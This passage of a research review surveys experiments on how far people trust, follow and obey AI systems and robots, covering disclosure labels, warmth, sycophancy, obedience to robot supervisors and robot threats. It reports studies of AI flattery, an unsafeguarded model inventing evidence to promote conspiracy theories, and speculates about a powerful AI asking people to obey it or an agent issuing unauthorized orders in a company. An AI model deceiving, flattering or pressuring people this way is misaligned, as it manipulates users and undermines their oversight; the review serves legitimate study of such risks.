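The case for Article 50's identity label is strongest where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a person, as they might on the phone or on social media. The British experiment cannot test this, because nearly everyone recognized the chatbot. Two studies of conspiracy beliefs can test it, but their results conflict.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they would talk with an AI and the rest that they would talk with an "expert", which many took to mean a human. Everyone actually talked with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and it made no detectable difference who people thought they were talking to.

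Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew their partner was an AI, and by nearly twice as much among those who thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group, which may have skewed the comparison. Those people may have been harder to persuade in general, and the researchers did not remove similar people from the AI group. However, the excluded participants resembled the others in age, education and initial belief.

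If Ballot and colleagues are right, an AI gains influence by posing as a human, at least on health, and a truthful label would remove that advantage. A label could also let people refuse a conversation. The British experiment could not measure refusals because everyone had to complete at least two rounds of chat.

The requirement that agents disclose whom they act for comes closer to disclosing intent, but may still not be enough. All three groups in the British experiment knew that the chat was campaign outreach, and the two that learned nothing more about its aim still moved by about 13 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's separate rules on political advertising as a better model. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain how they target people, but they do not yet cover chatbots.

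## Whether apparent goodwill raises compliance

People become harder to persuade when they learn that a chatbot has an agenda, so they might become easier to persuade when it seems to mean well. An AI can give this impression, whatever its real aims, by stating kind motives, writing warmly, or agreeing with people and praising them. In experiments, people trust an AI that takes their side more than one that criticizes them, but warmth alone seems to have little effect. There is little evidence that any of these signals gets people to do things they would otherwise refuse.

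### Telling people that a chatbot cares

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2023) reports an experiment that kept the chatbot the same but varied what 310 participants were told about its motives. The researchers told some that the AI had no motives, others that it had caring motives, and the rest that it was manipulative. Participants who perceived a caring motive rated the AI as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The experiment took place when chatbots were new to most of the public.

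This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers controlled what they told people but not what people concluded from it. Someone may decide that a chatbot cares about her because she finds it helpful. The outcomes are also only ratings, which may not reflect how much a chatbot influences people. For example, people thought the supposedly Chinese chatbot was less benevolent than the American one, but they moved just as far towards its position.

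Nyilasy and colleagues found that people tend to attribute fewer ulterior motives to an AI than to a human. An AI's statement of good intentions may therefore also add little to what people already assume.

### Greetings, praise and emojis

In their flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues tested how an AI assistant's warmth affected people's decisions. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4, gave every participant the same prepared arguments against the experts. The warm versions also opened by praising the participant's question ("Great question") and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

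The neutral, untailored assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 0–100 scale. Adding both made it about 4 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent on a serious question, but they tested neither explanation.

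This is weak evidence that warmth backfires. Warmth made the untailored assistant less persuasive but made the tailored one about 4 points more persuasive. Averaged over both, it reduced persuasiveness by about 2 points, which is well within the margin of error. The loss from warmth alone also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, which had changed along with the style. Participants rated the warmth of the neutral versions at 4.49 out of 7, so the experiment compared fairly friendly assistants with friendlier ones.

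The assistant's style made no detectable difference to people's decisions. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant, so some people might have switched anyway. Still, many people seem to have given way to an assistant that made no special effort to be kind.

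Participants who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow it. Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on the assistant, was not detectably linked to their decisions. The study measured trust after the decision, so it cannot show which caused which. But the pattern suggests that in a technical matter like this one, compliance depends more on how capable the assistant seems than on how kind it seems.

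Warmth might matter more to people who are unsure of themselves. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, an undergraduate thesis, Oleksa (2026) asked 108 people to judge four moral dilemmas, gave them a chatbot's advice, and let them revise their answers. The thesis measured how far they moved towards the advice, so someone who started at 40, was advised 80 and settled on 50 had moved a quarter of the way. Overall, neither a chatbot that expressed care nor one that talked as if it and the user faced the problem together had more influence than a neutral one. But the caring chatbot had more influence among people with little confidence in their first answer.

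This result is only tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and participants barely noticed any difference in warmth between the chatbots. But Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which warmth made people more willing to accept an AI's answers mainly when those people were uncertain. They also cite evidence that people who saw a charity's chatbot as warm donated more, though this was a correlation, and generous people may see more warmth in others.

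### Humanlike agents that people like but don't follow

People can like an AI more and still follow its suggestions less. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, who had expected people to follow the agents they liked. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they thought the AI was, the less they changed their answers. In the second, people made moral decisions with a voice agent, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them. They liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one.

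Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. If that is right, an AI with a human manner loses some of the advantage of seeming objective. This explanation is consistent with the account in which people see machines as tools without motives, and with the flood-barrier result, where perceived competence mattered more than comfort.

The third experiment used a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. People cooperated less with a humanlike agent as the game went on, while cooperation with a robotic agent stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that did not cooperate. People may expect a humanlike agent to behave as a person would, and resent it when it lets them down.

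The last experiment, a self-driving car simulation, was the most realistic. The humanlike agent again had less influence, but participants did not consistently obey either agent. Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the difference in the agents' influence could be trivial or large. A humanlike voice is also an imperfect proxy for goodwill, because it may make an agent seem both kinder and more fallible.

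### Agreement and flattery

Agreement has much clearer effects than warmth. Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates people too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that took their side or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

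The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after a sycophantic reply than after a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, supposed human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
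| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people know more than any chatbot about what happened, but even there willingness to make amends fell by about 10%. In letters to the other person, participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of cases after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

People trusted the sycophantic AI more. In the live chat, trust in its abilities was 8% higher and moral trust was 9% higher. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint that the moral trust scale measures whether people think the AI is considerate, genuine and truthful, and whether they think it "has goodwill". So people credited the AI with better intentions when it told them they had done nothing wrong. They also thought they were more likely to use it again.

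These experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving AI in the live chat had instructions to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would find that annoying, so the difference in trust may have come from disliking the disapproving AI rather than liking the flattering one.

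*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and with mildly and strongly sycophantic ones. Average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the ordinary assistant and 3.73 for the objective version, and neither sycophantic version scored higher than the ordinary one. But ordinary assistants already flatter people a good deal. When Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on Reddit dilemmas where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Assistants therefore seem to lose trust by being blunt but gain no more of it by flattering people more than they already do.

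Cheng and colleagues also separated agreement from warmth. In their first experiment, half of the AI's replies sounded like a close friend and half were neutral and machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but it did affect what they thought of the AI. By the study's estimates, the AI's agreement raised people's moral trust in it by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when it wrote neutrally, but hardly at all when it wrote like a friend.

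That difference was barely statistically significant. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which flattery from a very friendly chatbot reduced trust because people found it inauthentic or manipulative. Too many signs of goodwill at once may make people question the AI's motives.

In the second experiment, half of the participants thought that a person had written the reply. They gave the supposed person about 1 point more moral trust, but flattery shifted their judgement of the dilemma by a similar amount whoever they thought it came from. This is close to the test that could decide between the two accounts of how people see machines. At first sight the result favours the social account, since people who see an AI as a tool have no reason to care whether it approves of them. (With about 200 people in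 each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.)

Flattery may work by leaving out the other side, though, which would be compatible with both accounts. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who hears only reasons why she was right to miss her brother's wedding will probably feel more certain that she was, even if she doesn't care what a chatbot thinks of her. This could also help explain why the warnings tested by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered trust in the chatbot without reliably changing how people judged their conflict.

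All of these effects come from short interactions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In one that lasted three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles, most chose the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. This fits the prediction by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that perceived benevolence matters more as a relationship develops.

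Asking for advice is different from following it. Flattery is also an odd test of compliance, because most people who have quarrelled with a friend would rather not apologize, and the sycophantic AI only supported that reluctance. To test compliance, researchers would need to have a flattering AI and a neutral one make the same unwelcome request, such as for a donation or an hour of tedious work, and compare how often people agreed.

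### Whether people return a machine's cooperation

Goodwill could also work through gratitude. People usually feel some obligation to return a favour, perhaps even to a computer, as Nass and Moon argued. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested the extent of this by having Americans play games for small sums with either another person or an AI.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Handing over the decision is thus a cooperative gesture that the second player can reciprocate or exploit. Participants in the second role expected this gesture from an AI (83%) about as often as from a human (79%). When the first player made the gesture, 75% of those playing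 with a human reciprocated, but only 34% of those playing with an AI did.

The gap was smaller in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at the same time and each does better by betraying the other. There was no significant gap in a game where participants would have lost points by betraying a cooperative partner. People therefore seem to have exploited the AI for their own gain rather than to beat a machine.

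Some of this may hold only in certain countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those from the earlier American games.

| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
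| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Neither Japanese gap was statistically significant. The ten-point gap in the Trust game could still be real, but it is much smaller than the American one. People who had exploited an AI also reported less guilt in the United States than in Japan, with ratings of 0.7 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6.

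The Americans' lack of guilt is reasonable, because an AI has no use for the points. In the Trust game, they reciprocated a cooperative move less when it came from a machine, so an AI that asks for something in return for past help would probably have less leverage than a person, at least in the United States. The machine's cooperation may still have influenced them. The second player gets a turn only after a cooperative move, so the game cannot show how people would have treated a selfish machine.

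### Friendly ratings for an AI that misleads

Apparent goodwill is an unreliable guide for people because it often does not go along with honesty. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued either for it or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence.

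In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. About 27% of its claims for a theory were false, compared with 12% of its claims against one. Participants nevertheless gave the misleading AI better ratings.

| Average rating | AI promoting the theory | AI arguing against it |
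|---|---|---|
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Strength of its arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Information that was new to them (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |

They considered the two about equally unbiased, and their trust in generative AI rose slightly more after talking with the misleading one. The second experiment, with the standard GPT-4o, produced similar ratings. (One pooled analysis of all four experiments reports better ratings for the AI that argued against the theories, which contradicts the paper's own abstract and discussion. Only a very large reversal in the later experiments could produce that result, so a slip in the write-up seems more likely.)

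Agreement is probably the reason here too. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that promoted one took their side, while an AI that argued against it implied they had been wrong to take it seriously. People seem to judge an AI's goodwill partly by whether it agrees with them, even though agreement doesn't show whether it is telling the truth. Participants in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues similarly described sycophantic models as "objective" and "fair".

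Although people found the misleading AI more collaborative, it was not clearly more persuasive. Its effect was only 1.5 points larger, with a plausible range from 1 point smaller to 4 points larger. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. After the AI had argued against the theory, the share who said they would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI had promoted the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Costello and colleagues think the rise may have been smaller than the fall because people are more cautious about posting claims that could turn out to be false.

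A misleading AI quickly loses its advantage once it is exposed. When a second AI corrected the false claims from the first experiment, belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found that people rated a manipulative AI's good intentions at 5.02 on average, compared with 3.51 when their screen pointed out its tactics. The people shown its tactics did not necessarily think it was less competent. If people follow advisers mainly for their competence, doubts about an AI's intentions could affect their opinion of it more than their decisions. However, disclosing intent did reduce persuasion in the British experiment.

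### A powerful AI that asks people to obey for their own good

None of these experiments tested how people respond to a powerful AI that says its aims are benevolent and asks them to obey it. The AIs advised, argued or played games, and none had any power over the participants. The results still give some indication of how people might respond to such an AI.

An AI's announcement of its own good intentions would probably influence people less than the statements in the 2023 priming experiment, because those came from researchers rather than from the chatbot itself. A manipulative AI would make the same announcement, so people who stop to think about it have little reason to be reassured.

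Such an AI would also have trouble using agreement, the form of goodwill with the clearest effects. Flattery makes people surer of what they already wanted to do or believe, but an AI that asks someone to give up her car for the public good is no longer taking her side. The conspiracy experiments suggest that she would find it less collaborative, but that it might still persuade her if it had enough arguments.

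People can yield to an AI that shows no special goodwill. In the flood-barrier experiment, more than half of those who had sided with the experts changed their decision after talking to a neutral assistant that never told them what to do. But they had nothing at stake, and the experts and the assistant offered only opinions about an invented city. People might be less willing to change a decision about their own savings or their children's school.

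Handing over a decision is also a bigger step than taking advice. People in the last experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues were more willing to have an AI apply ethical rules than set them. This suggests that people would resist an AI that sets goals more than one that carries them out, however kind its stated aims. But the finding comes from a single question about companies, and it provides little evidence about an AI that has already proved itself over several years.

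An AI's apparent power may affect people's choices independently of any goodwill. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 1,305 people played a version of Newcomb's problem. In the classic version of this thought experiment, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller sum on the table. The researchers made an AI the predictor without saying how accurate it was, and its predictions still shaped how people reasoned about their choice. People may therefore adjust to an AI they think can foresee their actions, even if it has asked for nothing and never claimed to care about them.

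On this evidence, a benevolent announcement would probably improve people's opinion of the AI but only slightly change how much they obey it. The AI's request and apparent competence would probably matter more. This guess is least certain for an AI that people have relied on for a long time, since even three weeks of flattery made users nearly as willing to turn to an AI as to their friends.

Researchers could test a small version of the case with little risk. An AI could divide a bonus among a group, tell half of the participants that it wants the best for everyone, and then ask each person to give up part of their share. Some groups could get the same request from a human. Detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people in each condition, roughly four times as many as talked to each version of the flood-barrier assistant.

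## Whether people follow orders and rules from machines

In most experiments, people obey orders from robots and AI supervisors less than orders from humans, but they still obey them a good deal. When nobody is watching, people seem to follow an arbitrary rule equally often whether it comes from an AI or a person.

Much of this research builds on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a researcher told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Many volunteers continued even though it troubled them. Later researchers had a robot give the orders, and most used boring tasks instead of shocks.

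### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had people change the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and participants did not know how many were coming. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or "Jim", a small humanoid robot, according to UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014). Participants had been told twice that they could quit whenever they liked, but when they wanted to stop, the man or the robot urged them to continue, using prompts modelled on Milgram's. The session ended after 80 minutes or a fifth objection.

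The man kept 86% of participants working to the end, and the robot kept 46%. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' impressions that some participants may have assumed the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual, and that some seemed to treat a person rather than the robot as the real authority.

The comparison favoured the man, who wore a lab coat, while the robot was the size of a small child. The robot's replies were also less varied, and it paused while a hidden operator chose them. The researchers explained these pauses as "thinking time".

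A follow-up, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), tested other machines. A disc-shaped robot kept 38% of people working, and a box resembling a computer server kept 50% working. The researchers found no effect of the machine's body or of whether it seemed to act by itself, and they suggest that whether people see it as an authority matters more. But an early report on these machines covered only 32 people, so the tests could have missed even large differences.

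In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025), Maj, Grzyb and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland repeated the file task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, and found a smaller gap in obedience than the Manitoba team had. People renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under a human. The university also reports that each file took an average of 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the human. Those averages can't describe a typical participant, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. A few people who had almost stopped working probably raised the average time under the robot. Counting them as obedient would make the robot look more effective than it was.

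Some of the same researchers also put a robot in charge of a version of Milgram's experiment (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023, *Obedience to robot*). Science in Poland reports that 20 people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor.

| Experiment | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, Canada, 2013 | 86% | 46% |
| Renaming files, Poland, 2025 | 75% | 63% |
| Apparent electric shocks, Poland, 2023 | 90% | 90% |

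The equal figures in the last row are weak evidence that robots have as much authority as humans. With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points. Nearly everyone obeyed the professor, so the robot could not have done much better.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) may offer the fairest comparison, because its human coach, like its robots, used only prepared lines and ignored any question that they did not cover. The coach urged people to keep practising a difficult search for military vehicles in radar images after they had asked to stop. Civilians continued for about 21 minutes with the human and less than 10 with a robot, and military cadets for about 28 minutes with the human and between 8 and 11 with a robot. A human's greater skill in conversation therefore can't explain the whole gap.

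This evidence doesn't show how people would respond to a machine that could answer their objections. No published replication seems to have used a current language model as the experimenter. The nearest evidence comes from workplace experiments summarized in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). In one experiment, online workers performed about as well under an AI manager as under a human and felt about as motivated, although people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. In five other studies, some of which used a manager based on GPT-3 (a 2020 model), people felt they had lower status under algorithmic management and reported more negative emotions.

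### A rule that costs money to follow

Urging people to continue mixes authority with social pressure, because it is awkward to keep saying no. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) removed that pressure in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*. They gave 977 Americans on Prolific a rule that nobody enforced, telling half that ChatGPT had chosen it and the other half that another Prolific user had.

Suppose Maria is in the ChatGPT group. Her screen shows 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, and a minus sign. One coin disappears every second until she presses "Stop", and she keeps the rest. The rule is to press "Stop" only after the minus changes to a plus. If she presses it immediately, she keeps $2.00. After five seconds she has $1.50 left, the sign is still a minus, and she doesn't know when it will change. It changes after 12 seconds, so if she follows the rule she gets at most 80 cents.

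Obeying therefore costs her $1.20. Breaking the rule carries no penalty and harms nobody. It also doesn't get her out of the study sooner, because she has to wait out the remaining seconds.

In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% of people followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The researchers had predicted less compliance with ChatGPT. Their equivalence test could rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction.

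The researchers paid each participant for only one of four tasks, chosen at random, so following the rule cost less than it appears. If all four tasks were equally likely to be chosen, the average cost was 30 cents. More people might have broken the rule if they had stood to gain $100.

People's other answers suggest why so many obeyed. About a third of each group said they would follow the rule however few other people disapproved of breaking it. In the ChatGPT group, 44% would comply if hardly anyone disapproved, rising to 74% if nearly everyone did, and the other group's answers were similar. People seem to have been influenced by the existence of a rule and by others' disapproval, but hardly at all by who had made the rule.

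Participants felt closer to other Prolific users than to ChatGPT. Within each group, those who felt closer to the rule's source were more likely to say they would comply in the hypothetical cases, but the difference in what they actually did was small and could have been due to chance.

The human in this experiment was also a stranger with no more right to make rules than ChatGPT. The result shows that an AI can match an anonymous person at getting people to follow rules, which is much easier than matching a boss.

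### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

People have a better reason to refuse an order when it is to harm someone else. In four experiments with a total of 1,701 people, a supervisor described as either a human or an AI gave participants such an order.

In the first, they imagined working in human resources and having to cut the salary of a single parent called Jamie Williams by up to $5,000. After they named a figure, the supervisor told them to cut $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first figure towards the supervisor's.

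People moved 31% of the way towards the human's suggestion and 24% towards the AI's. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have raised it to about $1,980 for the human and $1,760 for the AI. The fourth experiment replaced the imaginary salary with a bonus that participants believed would go to a real person. Participants moved 40% of the way towards a human's unfair suggestion and 29% towards an AI's. The human had more influence in all four experiments.

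One explanation is that people think an AI doesn't understand what it is asking. In the third experiment, a human boss described as having little empathy and foresight had about as little influence as the AI, while a boss described as having a lot of both had much more. But in the second experiment, describing the AI as able to feel emotions did not raise its influence. Participants may not have believed the description, since they still rated its mental abilities well below a human's.

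AI supervisors seem to have less moral influence than human ones, whether they recommend wrongdoing or good deeds. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) tested good deeds in six experiments, in which 1,642 people imagined a supervisor recommending acts such as donating to a colleague in trouble. When the supervisor recommended 416 hours of volunteering a year, people moved 67% of the way toward that figure for a human and 34% for an AI, though the difference was only just statistically significant. For a charity walk, the figures were 64% and 45%.

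Xu and colleagues think this is because people worry less about an AI looking down on them. That could also explain why the coins experiment found no difference. Nobody was watching Maria, so a human rule-setter could not make her feel judged. If this is right, machines will be weakest at enforcing rules that people follow mainly to avoid embarrassment, such as not taking the last of the office coffee. But these were imagined situations, and people may worry more about an AI's judgement when it really writes their performance review.

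### How a chatbot words a correction

The wording of an order affects how much it feels like a restriction. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with 158 people. Participants imagined that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as eating a large pizza against dietary advice, and told a chatbot about it by pressing prepared buttons. The chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles:

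- The direct version told them what to do, as in "You should not use a hosepipe."
- The polite version made a suggestion, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal", sometimes after saying that it respected their choice.
- The third version seemed to let its disapproval slip out before correcting itself. One message began "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean" and then suggested a watering can.

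Politeness reduced people's anger and their sense that the chatbot was threatening their freedom. The polite chatbot was generally the most persuasive and the direct one the least, but people found the polite one dull. The version with slips fell between them in persuasiveness. People found it more surprising and funnier, but it also provoked some reactance.

Some of the benefit may have come from the reasons in the polite messages rather than their politeness. Several of them explained why the alternative was better, for example because it was healthier, while the direct examples gave no reasons. The study also measured what people said they would do in an invented situation, not what they actually did.

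Politeness may not be the best way to soften an order. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people complied more with a direct request followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse than with a polite request or a direct request alone. They also found the request with the reminder less threatening. Cox and colleagues also cite a study of exercise robots in which a rude robot made people feel more competitive and work harder. An insult from a coach may motivate someone who already wants to get fit.

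### Legitimacy and the cost of refusing

Wording probably matters most when people can refuse without consequences, because someone who is annoyed can then say no. Two other influences can outweigh wording.

Legitimacy is the belief that the sender has a right to give this particular order. It can produce obedience without any penalty, but only within limits. A volunteer who renames files for a researcher would probably refuse to lend the researcher money. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that a machine's perceived authority matters more than its body, which fits this idea, though they did not test it directly.

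People may obey an order even if they find it both rude and illegitimate when refusing would have bad consequences for them. In most of these experiments, refusing had almost no consequences, and in the coins experiment people had to pay to obey. By contrast, *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that when AI systems assigned work in workplaces, employees found that following the system became the default and departing from it put them at a disadvantage. Colleagues presumed that the system's outputs were correct, and employees had fewer conversations with human managers in which they could ask questions or negotiate an exception.

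A warehouse worker whose scheduling system tells her to take an extra shift, for example, will probably be less irritated if the message is polite. If her contract allows such requests, she may feel that she ought to accept. If refusing would lower the rating that determines her future hours, she may accept even if the message is rude and her contract forbids the request. Her employer would then see high compliance and might wrongly conclude that staff accept the system. None of these experiments varied wording, legitimacy and the penalty for refusing together, so how they combine is a matter of judgement.

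### The machine or the institution behind it

Much obedience to AI may be obedience to the people or institutions behind it, just as a driver who pays a parking meter is obeying the council. The radar coaches had what researchers call delegated authority, which a superior lends to a subordinate. The file-renaming robots acted on behalf of a university, and at least some participants seem to have seen the people running the study as the real authority.

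The coins experiment has the same ambiguity. The researchers wrote the rule and asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose it, and 45 of the answers were yes. For the other group, 28% of the people asked in an earlier pilot had backed the rule. Participants knew only that ChatGPT or a Prolific user had "chosen" it, and they read this in instructions from the researchers who were paying them. In earlier versions of the task, where the experimenters set the rule themselves, compliance was about 58%. People may follow rules from anyone, or they may have been following the researchers' rule every time.

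To separate obedience to a machine from obedience to the institution behind it, researchers would have to have the two give conflicting instructions. For example, a robot could urge people to keep renaming files after the researcher in charge had told them that the study had enough data. Anyone who kept working would be obeying the robot, or at least finding it hard to refuse. The 2013 experiment partly tested this, since nearly half of the participants instructed by the robot stayed to the end after being told twice that they could leave. But the researchers never told them to ignore the robot, so they could reasonably assume that its instructions were what the researchers wanted.

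The difference matters most when an AI has no recognized institution behind it, or has stopped doing what its institution wants. If people mainly obey the institution, few strangers will obey an AI agent's orders unless it can impersonate a bank or an employer. An agent inside a company would be more dangerous, because staff would already be used to following its instructions and might not realize for some time that a new one was unauthorized.

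## Threats, guilt and pleas from machines

An AI agent that cannot invoke an institution's authority can still threaten people or appeal to their pity. In online experiments, people were less willing to make way for robots that threatened or commanded them than for robots that asked politely. When companion apps protested at users' goodbyes, users kept talking for longer, though many stayed only to argue or say goodbye again. None of these experiments involved a serious threat that people expected a machine to carry out, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to blackmail.

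### A cleaning robot that threatens to call security

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) compared fifteen strategies that a robot could use to get someone out of its way. It reports two online experiments, one set in a public place with 61 participants and one in a private home with 93. In both, participants imagined a situation where stepping aside would delay them. In the first, they were hurriedly putting luggage into a locker at a train station when a cleaning robot needed to get past. In the second, they were preparing for a party that would start in 15 minutes when a robot came in to vacuum the kitchen.

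The strategies ranged from apologies and jokes to repeating a demand three times. They included an appeal, a command and a threat.

| Strategy | At the station | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | "Would you please clear the way for me?" | "Would you be so kind and would leave the kitchen for that?" |
| Command | "Step aside!" | "Leave the kitchen!" |
| Threat | "Please clear the way for me, otherwise I have to call the security service!" | "If you do not leave the kitchen, I will go on strike" |

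After each message, participants chose between moving immediately, moving, moving after finishing their task, and not moving. The researchers counted the first two answers as compliance. They had expected the harsher strategies to be less acceptable but more effective, because hard bargaining between people can win concessions.

The harsher strategies turned out to be worse on both counts. At the station, compliance was about 41% for the group that included threats and commands, compared with about 86% for apologies and thanks. In the kitchen, it was about 26% for the harsher group and about 46% for the friendlier one, which included polite appeals. (These are typical rates for each group. Only about 20 people rated each strategy at the station and about 32 in the kitchen, so the experiments cannot reliably rank a threat against a command.)

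At the station, the command worked no better than waiting in silence, and in the kitchen, the threat worked no better than a simple statement that the robot would like to continue vacuuming. About a third of participants in the kitchen refused to move at all after a command or a threat, which the researchers interpret as reactance, or angry resistance. Nine people said, without being asked, that they would switch the robot off after one of the harsher messages. Threats also got some of the highest fear ratings in both settings, so people can be frightened by a machine and still refuse to comply.

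Part of the difference may come from the messages' content rather than their harshness. Several of the friendlier ones included a reason, while "Step aside!" did not. The threat at the station began with "please", yet people still rated it among the worst messages. Threats may also be unpopular but no less effective. Babel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two small robots tried ten strategies on 200 people playing a guessing game. The strategies did not detectably differ in persuasiveness, though people rated the threat worst.

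In the kitchen, people were more likely to comply with strategies they found more acceptable, but at the station acceptability and compliance were unrelated. The researchers suggest that people in public may give way to a machine they resent because they feel watched and less powerful, while at home they feel entitled to overrule it.

### Who is entitled to make a threat

People judged the same threat differently depending on who made it. At the station, they found it more acceptable from a human cleaner than from any of the robots. In the kitchen, they accepted it only from a member of their own household, whom most imagined as a partner or flatmate. They accepted most of the fifteen strategies about equally from a robot and a paid domestic helper. So the speaker's status may matter more than whether the speaker is human, at least at home.

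If status matters, people might accept more assertive behaviour from a robot once they expect it. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, an online study in which 335 people met a humanoid delivery robot at an elevator too small to share. The researchers first described the robot as submissive or assertive. It then asked for priority with a polite appeal or a command, and either went in first or waited for the next ride.

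People accepted a robot less when it gave a command, or when it went first after they had expected it to be submissive. Most gave priority to an assertive robot if they had expected one and it asked politely. Telling people in advance that a machine may claim priority seems to make the claim more legitimate, but it does not make a rude claim welcome.

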